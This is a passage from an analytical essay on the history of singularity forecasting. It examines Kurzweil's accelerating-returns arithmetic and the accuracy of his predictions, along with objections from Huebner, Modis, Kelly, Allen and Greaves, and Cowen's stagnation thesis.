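Kurzweil correctly called this a double exponential, although the formula he printed has t² in the exponent and grows more slowly. The model's acceleration comes entirely from rising spending. If N stops growing, the growth rate stops rising too, and spending on computers cannot outgrow the whole economy forever. The model also assumes that each new piece of knowledge is as easy to obtain as the last, an assumption that economists later tested and mostly rejected.

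The third step is no more certain, although Kurzweil reasoned that researchers are under pressure to replace an exhausted technology and that progress gives them better tools to do it. Computing had changed technology four times, which is encouraging but does not guarantee a fifth change. In Vinge's account of failure, no successor appears in time.

#### Computing costs and historical milestones

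Kurzweil's best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the machines used for the 1890 American census. Performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. Nagy and colleagues later confirmed with other data that doubling times had shrunk over the long run. Kurzweil fitted this formula to the twentieth century:

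calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Growth remained exponential but did not keep accelerating as the formula predicted. The formula implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2024. Epoch AI's doubling time for recent AI chips is 1.7 years, longer than even Kurzweil's figure for 2000. Kurzweil also predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, in about 2023. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he put the best machine of 2023 at roughly 10¹⁴ for $1,000, less than a hundredth of that.

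Kurzweil also applied the law to the whole history of life. Early cells took billions of years to evolve, *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands, and major changes in technology took a century or two by the year 1000 and a few years by 2000. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he charted this pattern using fifteen lists of milestones, so that the result would not depend on his own choice of events. He plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, and the points fell close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

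Such a line can mean that each gap between events is a fixed fraction of the time left until the present. If the fraction is one half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and infinitely many fit in before today. The pattern is hyperbolic, like von Foerster's population curve, but it reaches infinity on the date someone draws the chart. Theodore Modis, who had assembled the milestone data, rejected Kurzweil's conclusion.

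#### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known claim was that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Suppose that people made one year of progress per calendar year in 2000 and that the rate doubles every ten years. After t years the rate is 2^(t/10), and the total for the century is

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2) · (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

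Kurzweil apparently got a higher figure by counting each decade at the rate it reaches at its end. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Two of his other claims fit the same method. He said that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years, which matches 20 years of progress from the first decade, 40 from the second and 40 from half of the third. In a 2005 talk, *Kurzweil's Law*, he said that 90 years would bring 10,000 years of change and 100 years would bring 20,000.

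| How each decade is counted | Progress in 25 years | Progress in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At its opening rate | 50 years | 10,230 years |
| At a continuously rising rate | 67 years | 14,800 years |
| At its closing rate | 100 years | 20,460 years |

The counting method changes the answer by at most a factor of two, and a shrinking doubling time would raise all three totals. A bigger problem is that "a year of progress" has no clear meaning. Kurzweil defined the overall rate by how quickly fundamental changes of method follow one another, but he gave no rule for deciding which changes are fundamental.

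*How Much Progress?*, a post from about 2002 on Princeton CITP's technology policy blog, pointed out that if progress had always doubled every ten years, people would have made as much of it between 1992 and 2002 as in the previous million years. Kurzweil could reply that progress used to double more slowly, but he also estimated that the whole twentieth century had brought only 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. On his assumptions, the 1990s would account for 7 to 10 of those years, or roughly a third of the century's progress. That seems too much for the decade of the web and the mobile phone, in a century that also brought antibiotics, air travel and electricity in most rich-world homes.

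### Three arguments for a singularity

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for several different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools that year in an essay for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school had a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change is faster than people expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
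| Event horizon | Greater-than-human intelligence will make the future much stranger than new gadgets would | People cannot predict anything that happens afterwards | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can design still more intelligent ones | Each improvement leads on average to more than one other of similar size, until physical limits intervene | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law to 2099 is predicting what happens after greater-than-human intelligence arrives, and the event-horizon school considers such predictions impossible. The forecast also assumes that progress stays on its old curve after machines take over research, whereas an intelligence explosion would make it much faster. Kurzweil did extend the curve this way, predicting that $1,000 would buy the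 computing power of all human brains by about 2049. He thought people could say meaningful things about life after the singularity. He also stressed that growth would remain finite and would look like a sudden break only to people who had not enhanced their minds.

Agreement among the schools is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Shrinking doubling times in computing support Kurzweil's case but are little evidence of whether an AI could improve itself. If they have stopped shrinking, as they seem to have done, that would count against Kurzweil's law, but Good's feedback loop would still be possible.

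### How the view spread

The first organised supporters were the Extropians, a Californian movement that Max More helped found in the late 1980s. They wanted technology to remove limits on human life and intelligence, and their email list became a meeting place for people interested in the singularity. In a March 1998 message to the list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom announced the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which carried Moravec's paper on hardware and the brain. In early 2001 subscribers were quoting Kurzweil's new essay, for example in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*.

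John Smart, a systems theorist, started the website SingularityWatch in 1999 and became chairman of the Institute for Accelerating Change, according to Edge, an online magazine of ideas. The institute, later called the Acceleration Studies Foundation, held conferences at Stanford from 2003. Yudkowsky and the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build greater-than-human AI. It later concentrated on making such AI safe, organised Singularity Summits from 2006, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis later founded Singularity University, which brought the idea to a business audience. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives its prices as $15,000 for a nine-day course for executives and $25,000 for a ten-week programme.

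Smart's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) shows how settled the view had become among these people. Smart estimated that the singularity was 20 to 140 years away, depending on whom one asked. He allowed that each technology has physical limits but called the S-curve objection "astonishingly irrelevant", because information processing had always moved on to a new technology. He also wrote that people who understood the recent history of computing rarely tried to imagine a future without a singularity. But he estimated that only a few tens of thousands of people had come across the idea by then, mostly on the web. They had largely chosen to join the discussion, so their consensus is poor evidence of what informed people in general believed.

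Some outsiders changed their minds. The economist Arnold Kling at first dismissed Kurzweil's forecasts because he doubted that people could absorb change fast enough, a limit he called "adoption drag". At the start of 2008 he wrote on Econlib, an economics website, that taking the forecasts more seriously was probably his biggest change of mind. His reasons were that productivity growth had risen and that computing, genetics and nanotechnology seemed to be roughly on Kurzweil's schedule, though he would still have bet against Kurzweil on AI.

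Kling's evidence did not last, as American TFP growth roughly halved after 2007. He based his view of the three technologies on reading *MIT Technology Review*, which covers promising research and so is likely to make most fields look as if they are advancing well. He remained sceptical about AI, which later became the main reason for expecting acceleration.

### How Kurzweil's predictions turned out

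Kurzweil dated his forecasts, which made them unusually easy to check. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and so claimed 86 percent accuracy. "Essentially correct" meant that a prediction would come true within a few years, which he considered fair because his predictions were for decades rather than single years.

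He also interpreted his own predictions generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted music players clipped to a blouse as fulfilling this. To support his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, he counted cameras and MP3 players as computers.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. One of the nine rated every statement. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave the forecasts lower marks. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the forecasts for 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements.

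| | 2009, Kurzweil | 2009, nine volunteers | 2009, Youtopia | 2019, 34 volunteers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True or mostly true | 86% | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Partly true or undecided | 12% | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| False or mostly false | 2% | 46% | 57% | 65% |

The volunteers' figures are more credible than Kurzweil's, but they don't measure his skill precisely, because some statements were much harder to get right than others. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that drivers would use intelligent roads for long journeys and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, though almost anyone could have predicted the second. Many forecasts were also right or wrong together, and Armstrong had no other forecaster's predictions from 1999 to compare with Kurzweil's. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was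 very poor at assessing himself. Being right 30 to 40 percent of the time about specific and often surprising developments ten years ahead is respectable.

Volunteers unanimously rejected five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, all of them about convincing virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and artificial touch that people could not tell from the real thing. Chips made of carbon nanotubes had not arrived either. Kurzweil did better on software: he foresaw the wide use of neural networks, and his forecasts about speech recognition and machine translation had come true shortly before 2019. Albright had found a similar gap in Kahn and Wiener's list.

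In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medical progress would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, but nothing close to that happened. He had also applied his law to all technology, but by 2010 he was limiting it to information technologies and said that men's razors, for instance, did not yet qualify. He argued that medicine had progressed only linearly in the past but was now becoming an information technology, because researchers could read genes and test treatments on computers. The narrower law fits the record better, but it also lets forecasters excuse slow progress in any field by saying that the field has not yet become an information technology.

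### Do forecasters place the singularity within their own lifetimes?

Kurzweil hoped to live long enough for technology to keep him alive indefinitely, and critics suspected wishful thinking. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who predicted that minds would be uploaded into computers tended to expect this around the time they turned seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau suspected the same of predictions about other technologies. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, combined their ideas into the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the lifetime of the person making them. Kelly admitted he had not checked many predictions.

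Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the idea on 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of these, and only 12 of the 55 (22 percent) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In the same collection, AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI. If people placed AI just before their own deaths, older forecasters would expect it much sooner and the correlation would be strongly negative.

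These results are strong evidence against the claim that forecasters choose dates near the end of their lives, but weaker evidence against the looser claim that people choose dates they can hope to see. A forty-year-old who honestly expects AI in twenty years would also give such a date, so it would be hard to show that hope had influenced it.

Armstrong and Sotala found better support for another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this was a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column recording how people reached their predictions as one recording who was an expert. Kurzweil, Good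 and Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by type of forecaster. Among futurists, 47 percent put AI 10 to 25 years ahead, as did 54 percent of researchers working on human-level AI, but only 27 percent of other AI researchers. The groups are small, but people committed to the idea seem to have expected it sooner than the rest of the field did.

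Kurzweil does not fit the joke, because his date has not changed as it has approached. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would match human intelligence by 2029, when he will be 81, and he repeated the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his 2029 forecast as an AI that can do everything any human can do. He still expects the singularity in 2045, when people will multiply their intelligence by merging with machines. Computing has fallen well behind the curve from which he derived the 2029 forecast, but the forecast could still come true because it depends on software at least as much as on hardware.

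## 2002 to 2012: objections from within futures research

In 2005, the year Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, the futures research journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* carried a paper arguing that innovation had peaked in the nineteenth century. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) began by noting a "general consensus" that technology was advancing exponentially and would continue to do so into the distant future. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who developed navigation technology at a US Navy weapons centre, did this research independently. He had noticed that promised advances kept arriving later than forecasters expected, and wondered whether technology had a limit.

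### Huebner's count of inventions

Huebner looked for an economic limit to invention because he expected people to run out of affordable inventions before they ran out of possible ones. A canal across the continental United States, for example, is possible but not worth the cost, while a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.

He reasoned that if technology has no limit, each invention gives people more to build on, and the average person should invent at an exponentially rising rate. If it has one, inventing becomes easier until technology is halfway to the limit and harder after that, so the rate per person follows a bell curve. To see which pattern history fits, he used *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 important events. He took the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages and divided the number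 in each year by world population. He then fitted a bell curve that allows for population growth:

r = k₁ · P^k₂ · exp(−k₃ · [P^k₂ · (t − μ)]²)

Here r is the number of events a year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the year. The best fit had k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. The curve peaks in 1873. In 2024 it falls below three events a year per billion people, the highest rate reached in the Dark Ages.

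Multiplying r by P gives the total number of events in a year. Huebner added up these totals over the whole curve, past and future, and treated the sum as the economic limit of technology. He calculated that people had reached 85 percent of this limit in 2004 and would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

World population may be the wrong divisor, since many people live in poor countries that have contributed little to new technology. Huebner therefore also divided the patents granted to US residents by the US population. That rate peaked in 1916, then declined for decades and partly recovered in the 1990s. He thought his figures understated the decline, because education had improved greatly and the book included many minor entries, such as 37 for space shuttle missions.

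### Replies to Huebner

Adler (2005) collected reactions for *New Scientist* in *Entering a dark age of innovation*. Kurzweil reasonably objected that an arbitrary list of events could not measure innovation, but this objection applies equally to the lists behind his own chart of milestones.

Eric Drexler, who developed many of the early ideas of nanotechnology, preferred to track specific capabilities, such as the speed of transport and the cost of computation. He said that some had grown exponentially and others had not. He also expected engineers eventually to build desktop machines that manufacture goods atom by atom, which would lift technology far above Huebner's curve. He allowed many years for this, and such machines still do not exist.

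John Smart accepted Huebner's figures but thought that innovation was moving out of sight, into the software that designs products and runs supply chains. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports the similar point that a Model T and a Toyota Prius are both automobiles but have very different technology under the hood. Huebner answered that an innovation is probably minor if chroniclers of technology do not notice it. But many small improvements can add up to a large one. A chronicler may record the invention of the integrated circuit once and leave out the decades of doublings that made it important.

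Smart also updated Huebner's patent figures. In Huebner's series, patents per person had fallen to half their peak by 1985 and recovered to 75 percent of it by 1999. With newer data, Smart found them at 95 percent. American patent grants more than doubled between 1997 and 2012, although that total includes foreign inventors, whom Huebner left out. The patent data therefore soon stopped supporting a bell curve.

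The list of events has held up better. *Are we innovating less?*, a post from the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, describes a 2012 comparison by a researcher named Woodley. Huebner's rates correlated at 0.865 with figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, which counts contributions to science and the arts partly by how much space encyclopaedias give them, and at 0.853 with an index taken from Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. So Huebner's result did not depend on the tastes of Bunch and Hellemans alone. But all three indices come from general histories, whose writers may share habits. For example, they may wait to see which recent events prove important, or prefer inventions with a single date and a famous inventor.

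### Events per person and total events

Even with a perfect list, researchers would still have to choose a divisor. The last two columns of the table below come from putting approximate world population figures into Huebner's fitted formula.

| Year | Population, billions | Events per billion people | Total events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1873 | 1.3 | 16 | 21 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5 | 34 |
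| 2024 | 8.1 | 3 | 23 |

Events per person fell after 1873, but the total nearly doubled over the next century. The total is a better guide to the speed of progress because technology is mostly shared. A vaccine or a transistor is useful to everyone, no matter how many people were alive when it was invented. The rate per person is closer to a measure of research productivity. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that innovators had become a smaller share of world population, which would lower Huebner's rate even if each innovator achieved as much as before.

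The total falls after 1980 in the fitted curve, but it may not fall in the data. Adler puts the rate in the early 2000s at seven events a year per billion people, or about 45 a year in total, which is more than the curve shows for any date.

The estimate of 85 percent is weaker still. The area under a bell curve is finite, so fitting one to the data will always produce a limit, even if technology has none. If people produced 40 important inventions every year from now on, the rate per person would fall as population grew, but technology would never approach a ceiling. Huebner compared a world with a nearby limit to one in which each person invents at an exponentially rising rate, and did not consider the cases in between.

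Checking the projection for 2024 would require a new list compiled to the same standard. Huebner told Adler that he was not predicting a new dark age. His formula still gives about 23 important events for 2024, slightly more than in 1873.

Huebner offered another explanation for his data, that people might be approaching the limits of the human brain, since they already received far more information than they could process. In that case, he suggested, a few key inventions could raise the rate of innovation again, including AI, better ways to filter information, and a genetically engineered organism of high intelligence. Unlike an economic limit, a limit of the brain would not slow machines as much as people.

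### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting consultancy in Switzerland, took a position between Huebner and Kurzweil. He told Adler that the rate of change was at its peak, with as much change ahead as behind. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued that no exponential in nature lasts. He thought that products, technologies and economies level off, as the number of rabbits in a fenced field does, so every real exponential is the beginning of an S-curve.

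He then calculated when the difference becomes visible. Let M be the ceiling, α the early growth rate and t₀ the date at which growth is halfway to the ceiling. The S-curve X and the exponential E that it resembles early on are

X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))) and E = M · e^(α(t − t₀))

If p is the share of the ceiling that X has reached, then X = pM. Solving the first equation for the exponential term gives e^(α(t − t₀)) = p/(1 − p), and so E = M · p/(1 − p). The gap between the curves, as a share of the current level, is

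(E − X)/X = 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p)

When growth has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the gap is 0.13/0.87, or 15 percent. Modis thought most people would agree that a gap of this size is unmistakable. (He described it as a share of the ceiling, but his figures are shares of the current level.)

| Share of ceiling reached | Gap between the curves | Ceiling as a multiple of the current level |
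| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 5% | 5% | 20 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 33% | 4 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

Forecasters cannot determine a technology's ceiling from early data because exponential growth and S-curve growth look almost the same at that stage. The two curves differ by 1 percent when a technology has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, and by 0.1 percent when it has reached 0.1 percent. Few historical records are accurate enough to distinguish these cases, even though the ceiling is ten times as high in the second. A technology that starts at 1 percent of its ceiling and initially doubles every two years reaches 13 percent, where the slowdown first becomes clear, after about eight years. It reaches 50 percent after about thirteen, so forecasters have only about five years' warning before the midpoint.

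Modis's own work on population shows how large the error can be. In the 2012 chapter he fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent. When he later fitted the same kind of curve to data since 1950, he got 9 billion people in 2040, with growth nearing its end. The first ceiling is nearly 200 times the second figure, far outside the stated margin of error. That margin accounts for noise in the data but not for changes in birth rates.

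#### How high is the ceiling?

Modis estimated the ceiling without precise data. He argued that a growth process has little effect on society until it reaches roughly 10 percent of its final size, much as a seedling can still be eaten by a rabbit. If computing was already transforming society, it could therefore grow only about another tenfold. As evidence, he estimated that American oil production, world population and Moore's law were at 7, 8 and 12.5 percent of their ceilings when they began to matter.

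These examples are weak support for a general rule. Modis chose the date at which each process began to matter, and based his ceiling for Moore's law on Gordon Moore's expectation of at most three more doublings. Oil production later broke the pattern. American output had been declining since 1970, but it passed its 1970 peak in 2018, after drillers learned to extract oil from shale.

Kurzweil answered the S-curve argument by saying that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limit. Modis replied that a series of small S-curves forms one large S-curve, which also levels off. In a response published with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil objected that he had never claimed exponentials last forever. He had calculated physical limits to computation and found room for improvement by a factor of trillions, comparable to what engineers had already achieved.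 He said most of Modis's examples, such as car accidents and GDP, were not information technologies. Kurzweil also accused Modis of reducing his argument to raw computing speed. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

By this point both men accepted S-curves but disagreed about where growth would level off. In another response to the chapter, Vernor Vinge asked how much computing power and what software would be enough to produce superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would get that far. The fact that growth must end somewhere does not answer this, since it could level off above or below what such an intelligence requires.

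### How Modis's forecasts turned out

Modis made specific forecasts, and some were good. In the 1980s, when many people feared that AIDS would spread without limit, he fitted an S-curve to American data up to 1988. The curve levelled off at 2.3 percent of all deaths, and the actual share stopped rising at about that level in the mid-1990s, before effective drugs brought it down.

His internet forecasts were less accurate. According to the 2012 chapter, the share of people online had reached its ceiling of 72 percent in the United States, would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union, and would grow from 18 to 33 percent in the rest of the world within ten years. He expected a second wave of growth there eventually, once poorer countries had built the infrastructure. By the mid-2020s, more than nine in ten Americans and EU residents were online, as were well over half of people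 elsewhere. Cheap smartphones and mobile networks had brought the second wave much sooner than he expected, and had also raised internet use above his ceilings in rich countries.

Modis found that an S-curve fit American GDP much better than an exponential did. Chi-square, a measure of total error, was 1,112 for the S-curve and 3,250 for the exponential. He concluded that the economy had almost reached the midpoint of its S-curve and that growth would slow from 2013. On such a curve, growth of 2.5 percent a year at the midpoint would fall to about 1.9 percent within ten years. Growth actually averaged roughly 2.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and was between 2.5 and 3 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024. The recession of 2008 and 2009 came near the end of his data and probably made the curve seem to bend more than it did. A decade is a short test for a curve that covers more than a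 century, but so far there is no sign of the slowdown he forecast.

Modis also expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. He took Poulson, a 2012 Intel processor, as evidence of the slowdown. Nvidia's 2022 AI chip, the H100, has 80 billion transistors, about 26 times as many as Poulson. AI chips are unusually large, so this comparison overstates the progress, but growth clearly went well past his limit. In each of these technologies, he underestimated how far new methods could raise the limit.

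#### Milestones since the Big Bang

Modis's best-known forecast concerns history as a whole. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reduced thirteen lists of turning points to 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to about 1995. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all 28 are equally important, with importance I, and ΔTᵢ is the time from milestone i to the next, then the change that milestone i brings is

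ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

An S-curve and an exponential fitted the results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The S-curve put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. The exponential put the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with change becoming infinite soon after 2022. Plotted against calendar time, the exponential is hyperbolic, like the pattern in Kurzweil's chart.

In a twenty-year update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that no such milestones had appeared and took this as confirmation that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary. Modis (2024) repeated the argument with all five missing milestones in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, a paper that grew out of a 2021 talk. The missing milestones are good evidence against a curve that becomes infinite in the early 2020s, but weaker evidence against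 a singularity in 2045, since Modis thought the exponential date could be wrong by more than twenty years.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet or the printing press. It came 28 years after the previous milestone. The exponential had implied a gap of 14 years and the S-curve 38, so the result was somewhat closer to the S-curve. Modis repeated the analysis with 14 human milestones, starting with the control of fire, and again found that change was at its peak. He expects the next milestone in 2050 to 2052.

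The intervals below come from the dates in Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*.

| Milestone | Date | Years until the next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial Revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, the transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI | 2023 | 27 to 29 (forecast) |

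The observed intervals stopped shrinking for a time in the mid-twentieth century, then shrank again, and have not started to lengthen. The decline after AI comes entirely from the bell curve Modis fitted, just as Huebner's limit came from his own bell curve. If another milestone arrived in 2035, the interval would be 12 years and the peak would have to move.

Modis found some further support in population growth. The yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, and its curve resembles his complexity curve about 25 years earlier, which is roughly how long a newborn takes to start contributing to society. But almost any two curves with a single peak look alike if one can be shifted in time, and he agrees the match does not prove a cause.

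Modis also raised a doubt about his whole method. If people forget old events and overrate recent ones, milestones will seem to crowd towards the present even if progress never accelerated. An acquaintance once told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He thinks that events of the highest importance escape this problem, but the latest set still depends on somebody's choice of events. ChatGPT supplied 25 of its 128 entries, and Modis then checked and edited those 25.

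### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, who named the Maes-Garreau law, accepted that machines might well become more intelligent than people before 2045 but doubted that much would happen the day after they did. *Thinkism* takes its title from his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to scenarios in which a new AI works out how proteins fold within hours, emails a laboratory to order proteins, and has working nanotechnology within days.

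Kelly objected that nobody can deduce how a cell ages from the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and living things grow, age and respond to treatment at their own speed. Physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. Simulations can run faster than nature, but researchers have to test them against nature before trusting them. Kelly expected AI to speed up science considerably, but not immediately or without limit.

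The limit depends on how much of the work more intelligence cannot speed up. If half the time a project takes goes to waiting for experiments, instant thinking would make it only twice as fast. But better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed, by choosing more informative ones or getting more from old data. A reader commenting on Kelly's essay points to the increasingly detailed digital models of the physical world that scientists use, where experimenting on the model is a kind of thinking.

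Protein folding, the example in the scenario, later gave some support to both sides. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as experiments could, and far faster. Its developers had trained it on structures that laboratories had spent about fifty years measuring, so it made much more use of the slow work rather than replacing it. Kelly's objection has little force in mathematics, where researchers don't have to wait for experiments on cells or in colliders.

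### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity was not near. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. People could get that software from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, by duplicating brains, or by building something equivalent from scratch, but Allen and Greaves thought that none of these would succeed by 2045.

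Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their argument that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated theories. The brain is an extreme case because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes a related claim that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. Unlike Kelly's obstacle, which would stay the same size, Allen's would grow as science advanced. In Sandberg's equation, the complexity brake means a lower φ.

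Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen cited only his 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the 2005 book. His main argument was that the genome contains the design of the brain and, without its repetitions, comes to about 50 million bytes, less than many computer programs. The brain's structures therefore cannot all be unique, and most must be copies of a much smaller number of patterns. This is a good reply to the claim that every structure has its own design, but it does not show that the brain is easy to understand. A short set of instructions can produce something very complicated, and biologists, who have had the human genome since 2003, still cannot tell from it how the brain works.

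That week the philosopher Lincoln Cannon made a different objection in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). Cannon argued that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand, so the difficulty of brain science need not delay AI. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, which have not produced a working copy of a human mind, but the general point was right. The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and other data. Their developers did not need to explain the brain first, and they still understand only part of what happens inside the networks. The complexity brake may well have slowed neuroscience, but Allen and Greaves were wrong to treat it as a major obstacle to AI.

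## 2011 to 2019: the argument that progress slowed after 1970

Huebner, Modis and Allen had argued mainly about future limits. From 2011, a different group of dissenters argued for the stagnation thesis, which holds that technological progress in rich countries has been slower since about 1970 than in the century before.

The three best-known versions of the argument differ on the cause. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thought rich countries had used up their easiest gains. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, thought regulation and culture had held back almost everything except computing. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thought the great inventions of 1870 to 1970 could happen only once. If Thiel was right, people could restore fast progress by changing laws and attitudes. If Cowen was right, they would have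 to wait for new discoveries. Gordon doubted that new discoveries would match the old ones.

### Cowen's low-hanging fruit

Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) argues that the United States grew rich partly on "low-hanging fruit", meaning easy gains from sources such as cheap land, major new technologies, and bright children who had never had much schooling. Education is his clearest example. The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib, quotes Cowen's figures that 6.4 percent of Americans of high-school age graduated in 1900 and 80 percent did at the peak in the late 1960s. No country can repeat an increase of that size. Henderson disputed all three parts of Cowen's case but found the one about education the most persuasive.

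The evidence on technology is less direct. Cowen (2011), in *Innovation Is Doing Little for Incomes*, compared his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in 1905 and saw the spread of electricity, cars, flush toilets and antibiotics. Cowen was born in 1962 and thought that only the computer and the smartphone had brought big changes since. He also found that income growth had slowed. After inflation, the median American income more than doubled in the 26 years to 1973 but rose only 22 percent in the next 31. At the earlier pace, he calculated, the median family would have had more than $90,000 a year instead of about $50,000.

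Median income is a poor measure of technological progress, because it also depends on how a country divides its income. A critic writing for Econlib (2011) objected that a shortage of new ideas should slow the growth of average and median income alike, and proposed calling the period the "Great Redistribution". Asymptosis' *It's Not the Innovation, It's the Distribution* gives figures from the sociologist Lane Kenworthy that separate the effect of slower growth from that of distribution. Growth in GDP per family slowed from 2.6 percent a year before 1973 to 1.7 percent afterwards, while growth in median family income slowed from 2.7 to 0.7 percent. Slower overall growth therefore accounts for 0.9 of the 2.0 percentage points lost from median income growth, and a less equal division of income accounts for the rest.

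Cowen replied that his critics preferred to attack the income figures and avoided total factor productivity (TFP). According to Macro Market Musings (2011), an economics blog, TFP grew rapidly from 1948 to 1973 and then stalled until about 1995. Cowen's reply is a good one because TFP does not depend on who receives the income. The TFP figures support a slowdown, though a smaller one than the median income figures suggest.

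Roberts (2011), in *The Great Stagnation?*, pointed out that "stagnation" means standing still, whereas Cowen often conceded that living standards were still rising, but more slowly. Cowen did not expect the slowdown to be permanent. He wrote in his subtitle that America "Will (Eventually) Feel Better", and by 2021, in *The end of our 50-year stagnation*, he thought new breakthroughs were ending the slowdown.

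### Thiel's bits and atoms

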